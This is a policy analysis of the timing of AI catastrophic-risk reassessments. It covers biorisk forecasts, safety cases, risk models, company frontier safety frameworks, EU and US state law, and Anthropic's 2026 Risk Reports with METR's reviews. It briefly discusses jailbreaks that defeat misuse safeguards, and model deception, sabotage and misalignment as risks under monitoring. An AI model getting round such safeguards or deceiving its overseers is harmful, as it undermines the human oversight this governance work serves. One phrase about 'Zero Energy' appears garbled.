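Assessors can save time after a trigger by working out beforehand how much it should change their judgement. They ask experts to estimate the current risk, and then what the risk would be if a particular test result came in. If that result does come in, they can provisionally revise the assessment the same day.

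The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated, under different conditions, the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. One condition was that AI would match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix problems in laboratory experiments.

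| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the annual risk |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protections against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that most of the experts expected AI to reach the capabilities in the study between 2030 and 2040. The median respondent expected AI to match the top team on a virology test only after 2030. When the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025. Anyone who had waited until 2030 to plan for that result would have been nearly five years late.

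This doesn't mean the risk had become 1.5%. A written test is weaker evidence of danger than the ability of half of all non-experts to make a virus, yet the median risk estimate for the written test was higher. Such small differences between the conditional estimates are probably noise.

The experts may also have pictured a different situation from the one that occurred. If any one person puts the overall risk at 0.3% and the risk given the test result at 1.5%, those answers are consistent only if that person gives the result at most a 20% chance of arriving in time, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. So the experts were imagining a result they thought unlikely. When it came, part of the right response was to conclude that the test was easier for AI than they had thought.

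A laboratory trial gave reason for caution about forecasts of how much AI helps novices. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt three core tasks involved in building a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models from mid-2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results. The median forecasts were that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would complete all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Virologists made the least accurate predictions, with medians of 30% and 40%.

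Before seeing those results, the same forecasters put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, months after o3 had met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%. The two studies used different forecasters, and the second defined an outbreak slightly more broadly, so this isn't a strict test. Still, it suggests the fivefold rise in the first study was a poor guide to what forecasters would think once the result was known.

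The trial itself changed opinion only a little. Of the 65 people who answered the follow-up survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked about possible results from a repeat trial with newer models. The median estimate would be 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the others succeeded, and 1.3% if half of participants succeeded. Those estimates are a better basis for a trigger than the ones tied to the written test, because the trial measures practical skill. A team that adopts them should still label the first revision provisional and ask its experts again within a few weeks.

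### Safety cases that show what to reopen

Redoing the whole assessment after a trigger may take months, and much of the old evidence may still be good. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can show which parts of the assessment the trigger affects. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. In older safety-critical industries, engineers maintain a safety case throughout a system's life.

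A living safety case links each claim to its supporting evidence and assumptions, with the date and the model version. When one of those changes, the assessors reopen only the claims that depend on it. Jackson and colleagues propose a similar register for risk models, recording how confident the modellers are in each assumption. The register would help maintainers see which assumptions a new incident report or test result is most likely to have overturned.

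Part of reassessment can be automated. Lee and colleagues summarise a proposal by Cârlan and colleagues for "dynamic safety cases", in which claims are tied to live measurements called Safety Performance Indicators, such as the share of harmful requests that get past a filter. Software tracks the state of the system and helps people revise the safety argument as the system changes. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the idea on a safety case about cyber capabilities. However, a measurement can stay within its limits after the reason for trusting it is gone, for example because attackers have switched to a method that the filter doesn't log.

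Lee and colleagues' own "continuous-evolution pattern" is a template for arguing that a system is still acceptably safe after an update. The developer has to show four things:

- It followed a formal procedure for the change and can undo it.
- The new version is not significantly worse than the old one on safety tests.
- The Safety Performance Indicators are within limits set beforehand.
- There is a record of who checked and approved the revised case.

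The template is sensible but untried. The paper's one case study, an AI system that helps evaluate bids for government contracts, uses a different pattern.

### One update, claim by claim

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a detailed safety case for an imaginary AI assistant. The main claim is that the assistant's safeguards keep the risk of large-scale misuse below a threshold. Testers try to get around the safeguards and record how long it takes. A quantitative model then combines these times with estimates of how many novices would attempt an attack, how long they would persist and how likely they would be to succeed.

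Suppose the developer now releases a more capable model, retrains the classifier that blocks harmful requests, and lets the assistant browse the web. The table shows how these changes affect the main claims.

| Claim | Relevant change | What to redo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helping novices in one known way is the only serious route to harm | New model, web access | Test for other routes |
| The test requests resemble those that misusers would make | Web access | Add requests that involve browsing |
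| The safeguards in the test match those in use | New classifier | Repeat the attacks on the safeguards |
| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | New model | Repeat the checks for deception |
| The testers are at least as skilled as novice misusers | None | Nothing |
| Account bans cost misusers as much time as estimated | None | Nothing |
| The estimated risk is below the threshold | All three | Recalculate |
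| The developer can respond before a failed safeguard pushes the risk over the threshold | New model | Rerun the simulation |

After a major release, only two of the eight claims carry over unchanged, so partial reassessment saves little effort. It saves much more after a small change, such as retraining only the classifier, which would require new attacks on the safeguards and a new risk calculation but no new capability tests.

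A simplified version of the risk calculation shows why the developer can't update only the convenient parts. Suppose that 50 novices a year each spend 40 days on an attack. With the old classifier, they lose a day to the safeguards for every productive day, which leaves 20 productive days. If each productive day adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks is

$$50 \times 20 \times 0.00001 = 0.01 \text{ per year}$$

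The new model raises the chance per productive day by half. With the old classifier, the risk would be 0.015, above a threshold of 0.012. With the new classifier, attackers lose two days for every productive day. That leaves them 13.3 productive days and brings the risk back to 0.01. If the developer tested only the new classifier and kept the old capability figure, it would report 0.0067 and wrongly conclude that the update had made the assistant safer.

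The last claim in the table is easy to overlook because nothing about the response team has changed. Clymer and colleagues allow the developer one month to respond to a serious failure. In their simulation, the risk passes the threshold three months after somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, which defeats the safeguards for any request, so a month is quick enough. But a more capable model would help attackers succeed sooner. If the three months shrank to six weeks, the developer's margin would fall from two months to about two weeks. The case also doesn't cover attacks that need only a few requests, since the harm could be done before anyone responds.

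### Risk models with replaceable inputs

Quantitative risk models take partial updating further, because assessors can change one number and recalculate the rest. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models, each for a different kind of cyberattack. Each model estimates yearly damage from four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does.

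The replaceable inputs are an AI system's scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For one of the nine risk models, nine human experts estimated how each factor would change at different scores, in two rounds with a discussion between them. For the other eight, the researchers used language models in place of human experts. They then ran many random simulations to turn the estimates into a range of possible damage. When a new AI system comes out, a user can enter its scores and get a new estimate without consulting the experts again.

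An update therefore takes very little effort, but it can go wrong. The experts' estimates go out of date when attackers or defenders change their methods, even if the benchmark scores are new. Also, once AI systems can solve every benchmark task, the risk model will produce the same result for all later releases. Systems that can take over Zero Energy have probably reached that point or are close to it.

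The third problem is that capabilities tend to improve together. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, so the whole attack works about 3% of the time. A new AI system raises the chance to 60% at every step, but the assessors have new data on only one. If they update that step alone, their estimate rises to 3.8%, while the true figure is 7.8%. Jackson and colleagues warn that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified.

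Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. The simulated experts agreed closely with the human ones on probabilities but often gave lower estimates for quantities such as the number of attackers. They also predicted less total risk, and the gap widened as the benchmark tasks got harder. Replacing human experts with simulated ones would therefore make updates cheaper but could understate the risk from the most capable systems. For now, the models are more useful for showing which inputs matter most. If large changes in an input barely affect the result, assessors can safely postpone updating that input.

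### Whether small changes add up unnoticed

Partial reassessment depends on someone deciding that a change is minor, but several minor changes can add up to a major one. Ten updates that each raise a risk by 7% almost double it (1.07¹⁰ ≈ 1.97). If a full reassessment requires a 10% rise over the previous version, none of these updates will trigger one.

The continuous-evolution pattern tests whether a new version is significantly worse than the one before, which makes a series of small increases in risk even easier to miss. Suppose jailbreaks succeed 2% of the time at first, each update adds half a percentage point, and the developer makes 1,000 attempts against each version. The first update has only about a one in nine chance of producing a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. After ten updates the success rate is 7%, clearly worse than the original 2%, but a developer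 who compared only neighbouring versions could have approved every update.

The objection therefore holds when assessors compare each version with the previous one, but it is much weaker if they compare it with the last version they assessed in full. For example, they could require a new full assessment once the total increase since that version passes 25%. If each update brings a 7% increase, the fourth would trigger a new assessment, because the compounded increase would then be 31%. CUSUM can detect this kind of gradual increase when measurements are noisy.

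Counting every change towards one running total also stops a company from avoiding a full reassessment by splitting a large update into several small ones. Someone outside the product team should keep that total, since the people who want to ship an update have a reason to call it minor.

Adding up the measured effects of each change still doesn't reveal which changes are dangerous only in combination. Web access and long-term memory might each be harmless without the other, but an agent with both could carry out an attack over several weeks. Ten changes form 45 pairs, too many to test one by one. It is more practical to test the whole system from start to finish at regular intervals, even if every change since the last test looked minor. Elapsed time should trigger these tests because nobody knows in advance which combination will cause trouble.

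## Reassessment timing in company frameworks and law

Several AI companies have published rules for when they will reassess their models, and lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have made some reassessments mandatory. A company usually sets out its rules in a frontier safety framework, its policy for assessing and managing catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from 2023, and the company has changed its timing rules several times since.

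### Anthropic's compute and calendar triggers

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in a model's effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without improvements in training methods. If a developer doubles its computing power and also finds a method that needs half as much for the same result, its effective compute quadruples.

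Anthropic paired these triggers with a safety buffer, aiming to set its warning thresholds at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model passes the threshold just after a test, and the next test comes when its effective compute is four times as high. Effective compute can then grow by a further factor of 6/4, or 1.5, while the testers work, before the model becomes dangerous. If a model reached the warning threshold before stronger safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training.

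The time this allows depends on the pace of progress. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to grow by a factor of F is

$$12 \times \frac{\ln F}{\ln g} \text{ months}$$

A footnote in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives ninefold growth per year as an example of normal progress. Doubling that rate fits two years of progress into one, which gives 81-fold growth per year. At the normal rate, fourfold growth takes 7.6 months and the remaining factor of 1.5 takes another 2.2 months. At the doubled rate, they take 3.8 and 1.1 months. The three-month rule would therefore usually have applied first, and the compute trigger mainly protected against very large training runs or a sudden acceleration.

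### From three months to six

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) explains in its history of the policy that the last round of tests before the change had finished three days late. The teams had used the extra days to get better at drawing out what the models could do, and Anthropic wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing in future.

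A one-week grace period would have covered a three-day delay. Anthropic's stronger argument was that the three-month schedule had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. Its review found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Such tests can make a model look less capable than it is, which is worse than getting an accurate result three days late.

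Doubling the interval also adds about 46 days to the average latency and 91 days to the worst case, if the work after each coverage date takes as long as before.

In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team conceded that the tests had significantly understated the models' abilities, but said better testing was unlikely to have changed the conclusion because the models were so far below the danger thresholds. That was a reasonable defence in 2024, but it has weakened as models have improved, and long intervals between assessments become riskier as models approach a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached one of its thresholds for AI research, and that this took more subjective judgement than it would like.

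Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) also split testing into two stages. Anthropic would "routinely" make a preliminary check, and would follow it with a comprehensive assessment if any of these applied:

- Automated tests in risky domains showed at least a fourfold rise in effective compute since the last comprehensive assessment.
- Six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other techniques had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no good way to measure these gains.
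- The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, thought an assessment was needed.

*Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* records the objection that "routinely" is too vague and that Anthropic should have promised a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. The objection matters little for the calendar condition, since anyone can tell when six months have passed. It is more serious for the compute condition, because Anthropic would discover a fourfold increase only by running the preliminary check, which had no schedule.

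Anthropic's 2024 policy also dropped the sixfold buffer, because the company didn't think the science of testing could support such a precise number. The policy was looser about when to test but stricter about unclear results. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

### Risk Reports and the 30-day rules

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the compute trigger. Every three to six months, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report that gives its view of the overall risk from its models and safeguards. It still publishes a system card with each release, describing the model's tests and safeguards.

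Losing the compute trigger matters most if progress accelerates. If effective compute grows 81-fold a year, it grows ninefold in six months, more than the old sixfold buffer. The 2024 rule would have called for a new assessment after 3.8 months. Under the 2026 rules, an earlier assessment depends on Anthropic choosing the short end of its range or deciding that a particular model needs it.

Version 3.0 required each report to cover all models that were public when it was published. Version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, requires coverage only up to a stated coverage date, which can be no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic says this lets its staff write thorough reports without last-minute changes. The longest wait for a scheduled report under these rules is about 210 days, as in the earlier example.

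Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis of a single model in two situations. The first is when it publicly releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that a model used only by its own staff could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those it has already analysed. In the second case, it has 30 days to publish.

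The 30 days start when Anthropic concludes that the risks are significantly greater, which may be long after its staff begin using the model. Suppose staff start using it on 1 June, testers finish on 30 June, and the company reaches that conclusion on 15 July. It can publish on 14 August, 74 days after first use, and still meet its deadline. If it never reaches that conclusion, it has no deadline. Under the policy's one firmer test, Anthropic counts any internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research as posing such risks.

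The standard of comparison for public models has also changed. Version 3.0 compared a new model with those in the latest Risk Report, while version 3.4 also counts models that Anthropic has analysed in system cards or elsewhere. Under the newer wording, a series of small improvements could add up without any one model needing a separate analysis. This gap is limited because an earlier model counts only if Anthropic has published an analysis of its risks. Whether the gap matters depends on how thorough those analyses are.

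For a few months Anthropic used a fixed comparison instead. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. Under such a rule, a series of small improvements can't avoid triggering a report, but in time every new model exceeds the baseline and requires one.

Two of the policy's four capability thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. None is specifically about cyberattacks. The rule for internal models covers only misalignment and automated research, so a sharp rise in an unreleased model's hacking ability wouldn't by itself start the 30-day period.

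Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. Anthropic publishes a redacted version, discloses each redaction, and shows the full text to at least 200 employees.

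Anthropic must arrange an outside review, public or private, of all or part of a report if the Trust asks for one. Otherwise, a review is required only if the report covers models that have crossed the automated-research threshold and the redactions hide information that readers would need to judge the risk. Reviewers receive the report within a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment. Their comments may arrive up to 37 days after the board sees the report, and Anthropic doesn't have to wait for them before publishing.

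Anthropic has revised its policy more often than it is required to publish Risk Reports. Versions 3.1 to 3.4 took effect within 134 days of version 3.0. Two of them rewrote the automated-research threshold, which Anthropic says "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, a model would cross the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. In July, Anthropic clarified that steady overall progress doesn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. Anthropic logs and explains every change, but readers still have to check which definition was in force when it made a particular judgement.

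### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also dropped their compute triggers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, the compute triggers would have led to a test about every 3.8 months at OpenAI, 7.6 at Anthropic and 9.8 at Google DeepMind. The range suggests that nobody had strong evidence for a particular number.

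OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for tests during development and before deployment. OpenAI says advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less additional training, so it can release better models more often. It therefore relies on automated tests that can keep up with releases, and on "periodic deeper dives" to check that those tests still work. The framework covers new frontier models and major changes to how people can use existing ones, such as letting customers fine-tune them. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

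This is a sensible response to frequent releases, but outsiders can't tell from it how often the deeper tests take place. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework also contains almost nothing about the tests used to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Readers have to look for them in the system cards, which OpenAI publishes after making that decision.

OpenAI can disclose a finding quickly when it wants to. It reached its conclusion about Astra's cyber capability on 6 August, based on tests from the previous few days, and *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) is dated the next day. The 2025 framework set no deadline for this announcement.

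OpenAI has a second document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework covers risks of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A finding could therefore require action under one document and not the other. Under the legal framework, OpenAI records why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could undermine that reasoning. This is a good way to write triggers for reassessment, because staff have to name what would change their minds before they have a reason to explain it away.

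Google DeepMind removed its sixfold and three-month figures in February 2025. Version 3 of its framework, from September 2025, provides for "regular" tests of its most powerful models and of any model that shows an exceptional jump in ability. The company sets an alert level meant to trigger before a model can reach a dangerous capability between rounds of tests, and it can test more often if progress speeds up. This follows the same principle as the buffer formula, but outsiders can't check whether the alert level is low enough without knowing the interval between tests.

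Microsoft's February 2025 framework kept a calendar rule. It requires quick tests for signs of advanced abilities during and after pretraining, before deployment, and then at least every six months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. Models that show such signs undergo deeper tests. This resembles Anthropic's two-stage system of 2024, except that Microsoft set a schedule for the quick tests.

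### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The Act uses compute to decide which models these rules cover, which is easier than deciding when a risk has changed.

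The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that don't sign it must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements. A signatory gives the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the EU market. The report describes the model's risks and explains why the developer considers them acceptable.

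The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation has been "materially undermined". The Code gives examples:

- A condition that the developer had named in advance as undermining its reasoning has come about.
- The model's abilities, behaviour or tools have changed materially, perhaps because of further training or more computing power during use.
- People are using the model in materially different ways.
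- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New research has shown that the original tests were unreliable, or has produced much better ones.

These grounds cover all five things that an assessment rests on, although they cover access and outside threats only indirectly. The deadlines are less complete. If the developer plans the change, it must finish the reassessment before releasing the change. For anything else, the Code requires it to finish within a "reasonable" time after becoming aware of the problem. The only fixed limit is the five business days it then has to send the finished update to the AI Office, which takes far less time than the reassessment.

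Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this if the model's abilities, behaviour and tools haven't changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The first exception is the weakest, because attackers can find new jailbreaks for a model that hasn't changed. The developer would then have to notice this and revise the report under the general duty to update.

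A developer has firm deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which run from when it learns that its model was involved. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. While an incident remains unresolved, the developer sends updates at least every four weeks.

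Most of this information goes to the AI Office, not to the public. Developers publish summaries of their Model Reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Commission, which can see the full reports, has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026, so it can challenge a developer's reading of "materially undermined".

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The act distinguishes three kinds of event.

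A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and a system card can serve as the report. Each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The definition can therefore suit the product, but the company also sets the criteria for when a modified model requires a new report.

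A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and reports to the office in writing. Unlike Anthropic's 30-day rule, this duty doesn't depend on the company deciding that a model is unusually risky. However, the summaries are confidential, and a summary will be out of date if the assessment it describes is.

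Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include a model theft that leads to injury or death, and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Individual reports aren't public, but the state will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

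California's SB 53 also requires large developers to review their frameworks every year and to publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow their own frameworks. The law doesn't make every voluntary promise enforceable, however. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so missing a deadline in its Responsible Scaling Policy wouldn't automatically break the law.

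New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Companies that operate in both states will have to meet New York's deadline for most incidents. The shorter deadline will give regulators earlier warning, though the first reports will probably contain less about the cause.

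### Which triggers outsiders can see

| Trigger | Deadline | Decision-maker | Publication | Visible from outside? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: time since the last Risk Report | 3 to 6 months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Public, with redactions | Yes |
| Anthropic: release of a "significantly more capable" model | On release | Anthropic | Public | The release is, the judgement isn't |
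| Anthropic: internal model with significantly greater risks | 30 days after the finding | Anthropic | Public | No |
| OpenAI: new frontier model or major change | Before deployment | Senior management, on advice | Summary of results | Partly |
| EU: reasoning "materially undermined" | "Reasonable" time, then 5 business days | Developer, open to challenge by the Commission | AI Office, with a public summary if necessary | Sometimes |
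| EU: time since the last report on a top model | 6 months, with exceptions | Developer, open to challenge by the Commission | AI Office, with a public summary if necessary | Rarely |
| EU: serious incident | 2 to 15 days | Developer | AI Office | Sometimes |
| California: new or "substantially modified" model | By deployment | Developer | Public | The release is, the judgement isn't |
| California: risk from internal use | 3 months, or another reasonable schedule | Developer | State office only | No |
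| California: critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Developer | State office or other authority | Sometimes |
| New York, from 2027: safety incident | 72 hours | Developer | State office | Sometimes |

The calendar-based trigger is the only one in the table that is fully visible to the public, since anyone can see that six months have passed without a Risk Report. Outsiders can also challenge a company's judgement of a public model by testing the model themselves. If METR found that a new model's time horizon was twice its predecessor's, the company would struggle to maintain that the new model wasn't significantly more capable.

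Nobody outside the company can check this timing for an internal model, although a quick reassessment would help most in the early stages of internal use. Employees are the main check. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, and about once a year it commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. A reviewer could compare the date of first internal use with the date of the company's finding, but with about a year between reviews, a breach of a 30-day rule could be found long after it happened.

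Outside evaluators with access to the company could spot a delay much sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has begun working with "embedded evaluators" who have employee-like access, and proposes requiring them by law. The essay describes several voluntary steps that Anthropic hopes to formalise over time, so the company's timing rules may well change again.

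An easier improvement would be for companies to publish three dates with each analysis: when staff first used the model, when the main tests ended, and when the company reached its finding. Readers could then calculate the actual delays. By the time a company publishes the analysis, its development schedule usually has little commercial value, though the company might still object to revealing it to competitors.

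### Discretion or fixed rules

The history of these frameworks supports leaving the timing of reassessment to discretion. Three companies each chose a different compute trigger, and all three later abandoned theirs. Anthropic's three-month deadline led to worse tests, and its sixfold buffer was more precise than the evidence justified. Developers can also game fixed numbers, for example by stopping at a 3.9-fold increase to avoid a fourfold trigger.

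*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't keep. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and points out that Risk Reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to report about itself.

Flexible promises are also easier to abandon. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi describes flexibility as the policy's basic design principle and argues that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on for important decisions. The people who apply wording such as "significantly more capable" also face the consequences of deciding that a model meets it. An analysis takes staff time and may delay a launch or bring bad publicity, while a decision that no analysis is needed usually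 leaves no public trace. Even honest staff could easily lean towards the convenient answer when the evidence is unclear.

The arguments for discretion mostly concern how to test and how large a change in ability should count as significant. They are much weaker against a maximum interval between assessments. Anthropic's experience in 2024 shows that three months was too short for a comprehensive assessment with the staff and tools it had. A quick check every three months might still have been manageable, and automated tests have since made such checks easier.

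Discretion is also safer when it can only bring an assessment forward. Under the 2024 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer could order an assessment early but couldn't cancel one that the compute or calendar condition required. Under the 2026 rule for internal models, discretion can delay an assessment, because no duty arises until the company makes a finding.

A company could keep most of the flexibility by adopting a presumption, such as treating any model with at least twice the time horizon of the last fully assessed one as significantly more capable unless the company publishes its reasons for disagreeing. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, this would require three or four analyses a year, about as often as the shortest interval in Anthropic's schedule for Risk Reports. The chosen measure would need its own review date, because models eventually become too capable for any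 given test. The presumption should also apply to internal models, with the 30 days starting when staff first use them.

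## How company assessments kept pace in 2026

Anthropic kept to its own timetable in 2026, publishing Risk Reports on 24 February and 14 August, 171 days apart. Outside reviewers took longer, and Anthropic had announced newer models by the time their reviews were published. The February report also relied on information that turned out to be wrong or incomplete, which a tighter timetable would not have fixed.

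### Two Risk Reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February covers all of the company's models, including those that only its staff can use, but concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". It rated the risk from sabotage, in which a model tampers with the systems of an organisation that uses it, "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It rated the risk from help with novel chemical and biological weapons low, with substantial uncertainty.

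METR reviewed the automated-research section and published its opinion on 8 May, 73 days after the report. METR accepted the rating but not the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

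The wait therefore made METR's verdict on Opus 4.6 better informed but less useful. The review covers only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview 31 days earlier.

METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR recommended that Anthropic also report measures that would show such a speedup early. The objection held up much better than the rest of the review, and by the autumn the two organisations were disagreeing about this kind of partial acceleration.

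Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a coverage date of 15 July and appeared 30 days later, the longest gap that the company's policy allows. It focuses on Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor, Model 2. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic's staff were already using Model 2 heavily, so the report covered a risk that outsiders couldn't have assessed from public releases. The report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. An AI review can be very fast, but Claude belongs to the family of models under assessment.

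METR published separate reviews of the August report's sections on misalignment and automated research. The table compares them with METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's assessments.

| Document that METR reviewed | Starting date | METR's review | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot sabotage report | 20 August 2025, main cut-off for evidence | 28 October 2025 | 69 days |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026, publication | 12 March 2026 | 29 days |
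| February Risk Report, automated research | 24 February 2026, publication | 8 May 2026 | 73 days |
| August Risk Report, misalignment | 15 July 2026, coverage date | 20 October 2026 | 97 days |
| August Risk Report, automated research | 15 July 2026, coverage date | 5 November 2026 | 113 days |

Between 15 July and 5 November, Anthropic released at least three more models: Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Time horizons would have roughly doubled over the same period, based on METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

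If the February report's publication date counts as its coverage date, the latency formula gives an average wait of about 100 days for Anthropic's own judgement of a new development. The average wait for METR's opinion on automated research was about 184 days, and the longest was 254 days.

The depth of METR's work doesn't fully explain these delays. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, yet it appeared 67 days after the public version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. Scheduling and the exchange of drafts probably caused much of the delay.

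Anthropic had tried a different order in 2025, when it sent a draft of its pilot sabotage report for review at the August cut-off, made some edits in response, and published in October (Anthropic, 2025). METR's review came out the same day, so readers had an outside opinion alongside the company's case. But they saw nothing for 69 days. In 2026 they got the report after 30 days but waited until day 113 for the last review.

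It would be better if METR received the draft at the coverage date and published a provisional opinion alongside the report, even if only a paragraph long. METR's main verdict on automated research fits in one sentence and would have been far more useful in August than in November.

### The automated-research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is meant as an early warning that AI could soon be improving AI at a dangerous speed. SiliconANGLE quotes the August definition as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". In the public report, Anthropic said AI had sped up progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It said it had become less confident about this.

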